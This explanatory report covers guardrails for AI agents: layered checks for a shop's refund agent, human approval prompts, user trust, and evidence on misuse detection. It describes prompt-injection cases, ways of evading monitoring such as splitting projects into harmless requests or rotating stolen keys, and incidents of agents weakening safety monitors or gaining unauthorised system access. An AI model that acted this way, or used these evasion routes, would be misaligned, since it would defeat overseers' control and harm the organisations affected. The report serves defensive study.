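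How much of an agent's work a check covers depends on which routes the agent uses, so counting the routes checked isn't enough. A gateway that checks one route could cover nearly everything an agent does if the agent makes all its changes through one tool server. A coding agent that constantly runs programs would need much broader coverage.

A checked action may still be judged wrongly. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if it passes through a point where a rule could stop it, so a gateway that approved every refund would get the same coverage score as one that approved only the right ones. In its test, ActPlane allowed six actions and denied one, far too few to estimate an error rate.

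### A complete set of checks for the shop

The shop's agent has a narrow job, so fixed rules can handle much of the checking. The table assumes that a small classifier takes about a tenth of a second and a larger model about three seconds, roughly the times measured for Llama Guard and Caper's checker, respectively. Surapani and colleagues put the time for a simple check against a fixed table of rules at microseconds.

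| Boundary | Check | Harm caught | Harm missed | Delay | Action on a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Small classifier, which finishes before the agent starts | Misuse: orders to ignore the shop's rules | A polite false claim | 0.1 seconds | Decline the request |
| Courier's email | Separate model that returns only a delivery date and whether the courier recorded damage | Prompt injection: planted instructions | A forged damage report | 3 seconds | Send the case to staff if either value is missing or invalid |
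| Delegation | Fixed form that accepts only the order number, for a sub-agent that can only search | Overeager action: work nobody requested | Hostile text on the tracking page | Negligible | Refuse and give the reason |
| Sub-agent's return | Rule that accepts the same two values and compares them with the email's | Prompt injection: instructions from the tracking page | A false report in both places | Negligible | Discard the findings and send the case to staff |
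| Every refund | Payment-service rules on the item's price, the account on the order and the customer's daily total | Overpayment or a wrong account, whatever the cause | $40 for an intact teapot | Negligible | Refuse and give the reason |
| Refunds above $100 | AI judge that receives the whole case | Claims that don't fit the order or the delivery record | A well-prepared fraud | 3 seconds | Send the case to staff |
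| Reply | Small classifier and a filter for personal data | Another customer's address, or a promise the shop won't keep | A refund that has already gone out | 0.1 seconds | Hold the reply and ask for a new one |
| Computer and network | Limits that allow only the order database, the payment service, the courier's site and the shop's messaging and model services | Data sent to an unapproved site | Harm through a permitted connection | Negligible | Block the connection and alert staff |

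These checks would add about three seconds to an ordinary refund and six to a large one. A general assistant couldn't use such a simple form for delegation, because its tasks vary too much. It would need a model to compare each delegated task with the user's request, which would add a few seconds each time.

If the shop could install only one check, it should be the rules in the payment service. They cover refunds from any agent and limit the loss whatever its cause. The checks on the courier's text should probably come next, since they also protect decisions the payment rules don't cover, such as whether the teapot was damaged.

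*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, agents without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, across 28 conversations. The guard blocked every call that the policy denied.

When the guard explained its refusals, agents completed only slightly fewer tasks: 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could be due to chance. When it gave no explanation, they completed 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now gives its agent only the fixed message "Blocked by classifier" in most sessions, so the shop would do better to write its own refusal messages.

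The shop can test its coverage by comparing two records, as Toyoda and colleagues did. Each month, it can match the payment provider's list of refunds against its own log of approvals. If the provider lists 1,000 refunds and only 990 have a matching approval, either ten refunds went out without a check or the log is incomplete. The shop should find out which before relying on the check's measured error rates.

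## Human approval and user trust

Several of the shop's checks send cases to staff, whose review serves as another check. Staff can use knowledge that no classifier receives, such as what a customer said on the phone the day before. But people lose concentration when they review the same kind of request all day, and many turn approval requests off. Automatic guardrails have begun to replace human approval, and whether that is safe depends partly on whether users trust the guardrails to the right degree.

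### How a run pauses for a person

In OpenAI's software kit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent proposes a call to that tool, four things happen:

1. The kit records the call as an "interruption" and doesn't run it.
2. It returns the interruption to the shop's application, along with the state of the run.
3. The application collects a decision, either from a person or from a policy the developer has written.
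4. The application resumes the same run from that state, with the call approved or rejected.

Because the application can store the state, a manager can approve a refund the next morning and the agent will continue from where it stopped. The pause works the same way when the call comes from a sub-agent. During a long wait, a colleague may refund the customer by phone, so the shop should run its payment rules after the approval, even if it already ran them before.

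OpenAI suggests asking for approval before actions such as cancelling an order, making an edit, running a shell command or making a sensitive call through MCP. A coding agent runs shell commands constantly, so its users need narrower criteria for when to require approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more comfortable granting read-only access than other permissions, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or administrator rights (56%).

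People who normally leave approval to auto mode make similar exceptions where mistakes are hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. One engineer goes back to approving every call when he works on live infrastructure, and another has set the checker not to approve messages to other people.

### How often people notice a dangerous command

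Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts this rate with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. But users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the contrast is weak evidence about how well they spot danger.

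Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026, measured how often people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. The testers, hired for a coding study, knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's permission checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate did not change.

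The sample is large enough to make the 13.6% precise (95% interval about 12% to 16%), but the testers worked in a test environment. A deleted folder would not have harmed them there, so they may have been less careful than engineers working on their own systems. Knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful, or more eager to finish quickly, so the net effect is unclear.

Planting only one dangerous command per tester was sensible, because a tester who had caught one would have started looking for more. But it means the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random, and the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been the hastiest from the start, so some of the decline may not be due to fatigue.

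Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the people or the checker refused in this study, so the comparison leaves out false blocks. The checker wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary calls, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The dangerous commands in the study were also obvious. Independent researchers found that the same checker missed most out-of-scope actions when users left the limits of a task unstated. The study is good evidence that people seldom catch an obvious danger among routine prompts, but weaker evidence of the exact rate in real work.

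Practitioners describe their own reviewing only slightly more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

If each prompt makes the next one less effective, asking more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of reviewers who tire, not an experiment on people. The tester study's figures give a rough illustration. Suppose the 60th action in a session is dangerous. If the harness has asked for approval of every action, the reviewer has about a 5% chance of refusing this one. If the harness asks only about the riskiest-looking tenth of actions,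 the reviewer has seen only about five prompts and has about a 17% chance of refusing the dangerous action when asked about it. Assuming the harness flags that action 70% of the time, the overall chance of stopping it is about 12%, which is still low but more than double the 5%.

### When users turn the prompts off

Many users have already turned off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had allow rules for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

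Dangerous commands can therefore go ahead either because users don't pay enough attention to prompts or because the session has no prompts. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and users in the rest refuse dangerous commands as often as the testers did (13.6% of the time), about 90% of dangerous commands go ahead (1 − 0.75 × 0.136). This assumes that such commands are equally common in both kinds of session. Even if users refused every dangerous command they were prompted about, the sessions without prompts would still be unprotected.

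*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent take all actions without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, neither `python3 setup.py` nor `make clean` shows the user what it will do. These reports can't show how often skipping prompts leads to damage, because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong.

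Users have few good alternatives to constant permission prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents. They found that often the only alternative a commercial product offers is an automatic reviewer, over which users may have little or no control.

### What a prompt tells the reviewer

Better approval prompts could help users who still read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, one of the least informative options. Previews of file changes and summaries of plans give users far more information for deciding whether to approve.

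Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step.

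The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
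| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among people who read the consequence statement than among those who read the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the analysis was not preregistered. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either format.

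Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which gave people a reason to keep reading, but in Anthropic's study the dangerous prompt was one among dozens. Detailed prompts also take time, and fifty decisions at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour. The shop should therefore save detailed prompts for the few refunds that its rules can't settle. For the courier's email, a useful prompt would show that the refund is going to an account that appears in the email but not on the order.

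Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares three designs in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

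People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, and people who had the model's help blocked 54%. Those who wrote their own rules blocked 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. The people with rules received fewer prompts, 11 on average compared with 18, so tiredness can't explain their higher approval rate.

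The results should be read with some caution, partly because many travellers would appreciate some of the unrequested actions. For example, 88% of the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Late in recruitment, Yan also assigned new participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison was not fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, although one had let through noticeably more unrequested actions.

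### Three meanings of trust

Users can feel in control of an agent without being well protected, and the word "trust" often obscures the difference. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system in a survey. Reliance is what they do, such as letting an agent pay refunds without checking them. Appropriate reliance means relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reviews research that separates the three. Stated trust often affects reliance, but some people trust a system and still make the final decision themselves, for instance because they will be held accountable for it.

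A guardrail can lead people to say they trust an agent more, and to rely on it more, without making their reliance more appropriate. Suppose 20 of the shop's proposed refunds each month are bad, and staff who read every refund catch half of them, so ten go out. The shop then installs a guardrail that catches eight of the 20. Staff see its alerts, assume the system protects them and stop reading. Twelve bad refunds now go out, even though staff would say they trust the agent more. If they had kept reading, and their errors were independent of the guardrail's, only six would have gone out.

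The result depends on how good the guardrail is. If it caught 17 of the 20 bad refunds, the shop would be better off even if the staff stopped reading. A guardrail can therefore make reliance more appropriate by making the agent safer, even if users get no better at telling good refunds from bad. Anthropic's case for auto mode is similar. Testers refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, so little protection is lost when a checker that catches 89% takes over, provided that the commands in real work resemble those in the study.

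### Warnings and visible plans

Warnings are meant to help users decide when not to rely on an agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 303 people who completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. Some participants saw a single disclaimer at the start, some saw a small reminder beside every response, and some got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

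People noticed something unusual in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the interrupting alert. The share who could correctly describe the attack rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert. The alert worked best when people could easily check the agent's work. Half noticed a problem in a web search task, but only 15% did when comparing travel options or reviewing emails. The exact differences are uncertain because the paper reports the sizes of the three groups inconsistently.

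People who missed the attack often said they trusted AI agents more after the experiment, and the increase was larger among those who had received reminders or alerts. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues argue that users took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system. If so, the warnings raised stated trust among people the agent had just deceived. However, every group received some kind of warning, so some of the increase may have come from using a helpful agent for half an hour.

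Showing users the agent's plan did not solve the problem either. In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. After reading each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. The researchers counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

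All four groups gave calibrated answers about half the time. Someone who always answered yes would have done about as well, because the agent's original plans were sound in three of the six tasks. In the three tasks with flawed plans, no more than 27% of any group gave a calibrated answer. Neither editing the plan nor approving steps had a significant effect on stated trust, but doing both made the work more demanding.

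User involvement improved some outcomes and worsened others. When users could correct each step of a trip to Japan, the agent carried out the task properly 23% of the time, up from 6% when it ran automatically. But when they could edit a sound plan for setting an alarm, some of them broke it, and the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. It may still be better to ask users to approve plans than individual commands, since they are more willing to reject plans, but a plausible plan can easily mislead them. The models in this experiment are now old. Newer ones probably write fewer flawed plans, though the flaws may be harder to recognise.

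### False blocks and unexplained refusals

A guardrail that stops legitimate work gives users a reason to dislike the agent or look for a way around the guardrail. Experiments on refusals, mostly with chatbots, show that refusals clearly reduce user satisfaction. The evidence that they reduce trust is weaker.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant read a request with an assigned motive, innocent or malicious. The chatbot either complied fully, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, suggested a safer topic, or gave a general answer without usable details. It therefore refused some innocent requests, much as a guardrail does when it blocks them by mistake.

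Every kind of refusal lowered people's ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Flat refusals did the most harm, and adding an explanation helped somewhat. General answers, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, did less than half as much damage as flat refusals. The user's motive made little difference overall, and people preferred full compliance even with malicious requests. User satisfaction is therefore a bad measure of whether a guardrail is blocking the right things.

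Partial compliance, in which a chatbot avoids saying that it has refused, could be harmful in an agent. The researchers call this effect an illusion of compliance. If a guardrail blocked a refund and the shop's agent replied with friendly general remarks about refunds, the customer might assume the money was on its way. A clear statement that the refund has not gone through would probably be less pleasant to read, but it would let the customer act on the facts.

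In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals by having 599 people rate 18 answers each. The answers included correct ones, false ones and, in most groups, either two or four refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate.

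Explaining refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore help little when a guardrail blocks people often, which is a reason to reduce false blocks before improving the explanations.

The refusals did not significantly change how people rated the system overall, on a scale that included trustworthiness, reliability and willingness to use it again. However, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. The refusals also did not lead people to see the remaining answers as more accurate.

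These were general-knowledge questions with nothing at stake, and the system said it had found too little or conflicting information, not that a safety rule had stopped it. A false block that ends a long agent run is far worse for the user, so it may damage trust in a way that Nahar and colleagues could not detect. This is consistent with behaviour in real products. According to Anthropic, frequent permission prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto towards skipping the checks altogether.

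### How much autonomy users grant

Usage data can show how much users rely on an agent, but not whether they rely on it appropriately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests better models were not the only cause.

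Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That would be close to appropriate reliance if people interrupted mainly when the agent was going wrong, but the figures don't show that they did. The Decoder, a technology news site, also points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Autonomy may also have grown because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before they became experienced or, as Anthropic acknowledges, because some users were only changing default settings that never suited them.

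Auto mode has since replaced those defaults in Claude Code, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Users now rely on the agent much more, but their opinion of it may not have changed.

Some independent evidence suggests that guardrails make people more willing to rely on agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 55% said they were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards limited risky actions, and 82% said the same about a controlled or isolated environment. Three of their interviewees also said they paid less attention to requests in such an environment, which is sensible only if the sandbox covers the requested action.

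The claim that automatic checkers build trust in everyday use rests mainly on testimonials chosen by vendors. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic that auto mode "blocks at the right time", which gives his team the confidence to move quickly. A manager at Garner Health said that employees found it a relief. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, but the most active developers may have been the first to adopt it. Neither the testimonials nor this figure shows that users' confidence is justified.

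A better test would randomly give some users a checker and plant two kinds of bad action in everyone's work, one the checker usually catches and one it usually misses. If the checker improved users' judgment, they would relax only about the kind it usually catches, but if it only reassured them, they would relax about both.

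## Evidence that guardrails reduce misuse in deployed products

A guardrail reduces misuse if people do less deliberate harm with a product than they would without the guardrail. A count of blocked requests can't show this, because a blocked user may reword the request or switch to another product instead of giving up.

To find out whether its AI judge reduces refund fraud, the shop needs a comparison group, such as a random half of its customers whose claims skip the judge. It also needs to count attempts, since losses would fall anyway if fewer people tried. Finally, it needs to measure harm, which here is the money it pays out on false claims. This is the hardest part because successful fraud raises no alert, so the shop would have to investigate a random sample of the claims it had paid.

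The published evidence on AI products falls short of this standard in different ways.

| Evidence | Comparison group | Count of attempts | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid attackers testing request and answer classifiers | Yes, earlier versions | Yes | No, only answers to test questions |
| Real Claude Code sessions with auto mode and with manual approval | Yes, but users chose their own group | No | Yes, but only harm the user did not ask for |
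| Accuracy figures for monitoring systems | No | Partly, through another classifier's flags | No |
| Company reports on banned accounts | No | No | In some cases |

The tests with paid attackers are good evidence that better classifiers make some attacks harder, but they can't show what happens to misuse overall, partly because a criminal who fails against one model can try another.

### Harmful projects split into harmless requests

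Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built phishing pages and spying software to use against other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards did worse when the user broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over small sessions. Such tasks can look legitimate because many honest developers also ask for a login form or a script that forwards what visitors type into it.

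A single request provides only weak evidence of misuse, but several requests considered together provide more. Suppose one web project in 10,000 is a phishing operation, and each of six common components is three times as likely to appear in a phishing project as in an honest one. Finding one component raises the odds of phishing from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Finding all six, if they are independent, multiplies the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and raises the probability to about 7%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a ban.

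The system also has to identify related requests. Grouping them by account is simplest, but people who expect a ban often open several accounts. The Iranian user used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. In other cases, Anthropic linked accounts by their shared infrastructure. The shop could similarly link ten customers who paid with the same card and each claimed $40 for a broken teapot. Each claim would pass the refund cap, so the claims would look suspicious only when considered together.

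The most dangerous users may look ordinary when each request is viewed separately. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The median account used AI for 16 known attack techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used it for 30. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, but this group received the maximum risk score. It stood out because it had an agent link the techniques into a complete operation and make decisions along the way.

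#### Having the model assess the conversation

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to review whole conversations. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it could cause, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case, with a one-sentence reason. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few extra tokens.

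On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misuse, only about 7% of flagged conversations would actually involve misuse, which is why the urgency score matters.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out misuse that both miss. A user who has convinced the model that a harmful request is innocent may also get a favourable assessment. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This shows that detection has improved and that misuse had been getting past the earlier safeguards.

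#### What follows a flag

In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a post from the time of GPT-4, Clifford explains that a provider might warn a user whose requests repeatedly trigger a filter, then temporarily reduce the user's access, and finally ban the account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators review serious cases and try to identify who is behind them, then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

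Acting on a flag takes time, and the flagged user can carry on in the meantime. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and that how well it works depends on whether alerts reliably trigger a timely response.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Monitoring over time requires stored records, and many companies don't want their AI provider to keep any. Regulated businesses such as banks often prefer zero data retention, where the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days to detect misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. It then deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. Many regulated customers still found the policy hard to accept.

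Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, is Anthropic's answer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the design, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the released version. It works in four steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
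2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. When the systems find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security staff retrieve the alert and investigate.

Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage. Their employees can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use the conversations to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Automated systems still read everything, so the customer must trust that they do only what their operator promises. The customer has some control through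 its own access policies and audit logs.

In return for this privacy, the customer must review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank may judge alerts better than Anthropic could, because its team knows what the bank's employees should be working on, but a smaller company may leave its alerts unread.

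The new monitoring could expose a thief who is using a company's stolen credentials, or an employee working on a cyberattack. It can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. But if the company itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible. Checks on individual requests would still apply to such a company, since the monitoring doesn't replace them. Monitoring may also miss an attacker who rotates among credentials stolen from several companies if it analyses each customer's data separately, because each customer's records would contain only part of the pattern.

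Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or count of attacks stopped. The design has a sound rationale, but no one has yet measured how much misuse it prevents. Customers could start by having their own staff run a harmless imitation of a split-up attack and record whether and how soon an alert arrives.

OpenAI is developing a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the company was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system checks related interactions for misuse and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. OpenAI could then act even if the customer ignored the problem. However, it would have to decide what to do without seeing the conversation, so false alarms would be harder to recognise.

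### Serious harm in real Claude Code sessions

Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions with and without a guardrail. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10.

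Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

This comparison covers real work, where people had something to lose, unlike the study with paid testers. That makes it valuable, but the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to auto mode. At the time, users had to choose auto mode, which became the default in August. Some of them switch back to manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes one engineer who does this on live infrastructure. If many users do this, serious accidents would be more common in manual sessions even if both methods prevented them equally well.

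The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind was flagged, so they can't be used to determine how common serious harm is across all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind. If the pipeline flagged 100 of each, about six manual sessions and two auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm. If it flagged 100 manual sessions but 300 auto-mode sessions, 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions would be about seven, slightly more than in the manual group. If it flagged fewer auto-mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest.

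It doesn't give the number of sessions either. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, but with 100 in each it could easily be. If the grading model misses the same dangerous actions as auto mode's permission checker, it will also make auto mode look safer than it is.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would not measure misuse. The second scale separates harm that users asked for from unintended harm, and the published figures cover only unintended harm. If someone used Claude Code to break into a company, the session would count as having no unintended harm because the user asked for the break-in. The results support the claim that auto mode prevents more accidents than manual approval does, but they provide no evidence on whether it stops people who intend harm.

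The incidents that the companies have disclosed also mostly involve unintended harm. In 2026, OpenAI described cases of its agents misbehaving, including some where they weakened the company's safety monitoring. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. These cases show that safeguards can fail outside a benchmark. They also give a reason to set a fixed limit that stops agents from changing a monitor's settings, because a monitor offers little protection if the agent can switch it off.

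A count of disclosed incidents isn't a failure rate, and a company that investigates carefully and publishes its findings may look worse than one that does neither.

### What the misuse reports describe

Evidence about deliberate misuse comes mainly from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic published such reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report describes suspected state-sponsored attackers who used Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the work. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and weapons development.

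Agents played a large part in three of the 2026 cases, and in each, Anthropic acted only after the users had made substantial progress.

The first group, Chinese-speaking operators including at least two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided scouting and exploiting networks among many sub-agents. The group saved target lists and stolen credentials between sessions, so an agent could resume an attack where an earlier session had left off. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had taken students' personal data from an education company and entered a retailer's live systems.

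In another campaign, a single French-speaking activist used agents to carry out reconnaissance and review code while attacking European political parties, media organisations and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took data that included party membership records. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model. The activist rotated among the keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' legitimate owners. Banning the accounts linked to the keys is a poor remedy because they belong to victims.

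The third case involved a weapons group in northern Yemen that used separate instances of Claude Code to write guidance software, do research and review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic discovered the group through an internal investigation and banned the accounts. It has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

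A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic says it removed the account before the network had built a real audience, but the network might have failed without a ban, since most of the influence content in the report attracted little or no genuine engagement.

Anthropic also missed some misuse until outsiders pointed it out. It identified a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operation was already producing daily content for a local radio station.

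These cases show that determined users can make substantial progress before Anthropic bans them. They don't show when Anthropic usually catches misuse, because the company chose them for being notable and novel, and attempts that a classifier stops on the first request rarely make good case studies. OpenAI's misuse reports are also case studies of banned accounts, so they have the same limitation.

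### Why more bans may not mean less misuse

The number of bans depends on how many people attempt misuse and how many of them the company catches. The table uses invented figures for a company that bans 300 accounts in one year and 600 in the next.

| | Accounts attempting misuse | Accounts banned | Accounts not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Second year, if attempts double | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
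| Second year, if detection doubles | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

Bans double in both versions of the second year, but the number of uncaught accounts doubles in one and falls by almost half in the other. The company sees only the bans, so it can't tell which version is true.

In an analysis of 832 accounts banned by Anthropic, Guru and colleagues found that the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to users attempting more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify their techniques. Four in five had misused Claude Code, so agents are a common tool in this group, but the figure doesn't measure how many Claude Code users are criminals.

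Higher risk scores don't necessarily mean more damage either, because each score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that working malware would still get a high score even if nobody had used it yet, which is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first.

Bans probably prevent some misuse. A banned user loses time and has to find another way in, which may be enough to stop someone with little money or skill. A company could help show how well bans work by reporting how many banned users return, how long they take, and how much damage they had done before the ban. A fall in damage per case would be much better evidence of success than a rise in the number of bans.

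#### The missing cases on Fable and Mythos

The misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with its strongest safeguards to date. This pattern looks more like a reduction in misuse, and is what one would expect if those safeguards worked.

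Other explanations are possible. Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period the report covers, and complex cases take time to find. It may also have had fewer users overall. Attackers may have evaded detection, and the company can report only the misuse it discovers.

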